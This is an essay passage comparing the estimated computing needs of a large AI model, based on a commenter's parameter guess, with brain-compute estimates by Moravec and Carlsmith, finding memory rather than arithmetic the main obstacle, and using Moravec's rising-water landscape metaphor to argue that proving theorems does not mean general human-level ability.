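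The computing needed to run these models may actually be close to some brain estimates. In the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, a commenter guesses that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, and uses around 800 billion of them for each word or part of a word. At two operations per parameter and 100 words a second:

800 billion × 2 × 100 = 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second

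This number of operations is slightly above Moravec's estimate for the brain and below Carlsmith's. Going by its 8-bit rating, $1,000 worth of an RTX 5090 could perform that many operations, but it could not hold the model. At one byte each, 10 trillion parameters fill 10,000 gigabytes, which would take 313 cards costing about $625,000 in total at launch prices. A difficult proof may also need many copies of the model working for days. The model's size is a guess, but if it is roughly right, memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic to running such a model on a $1,000 machine.

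The proofs also don't show that machines have reached human level in general. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape being flooded by rising computer power. Arithmetic and memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People find proofs hard and walking easy because the ability to walk has been evolving for far longer. In 1998 Moravec expected the water to take another half century to cover the peaks, so by his account a machine could prove a famous theorem long before it could do everything a person does without thinking.
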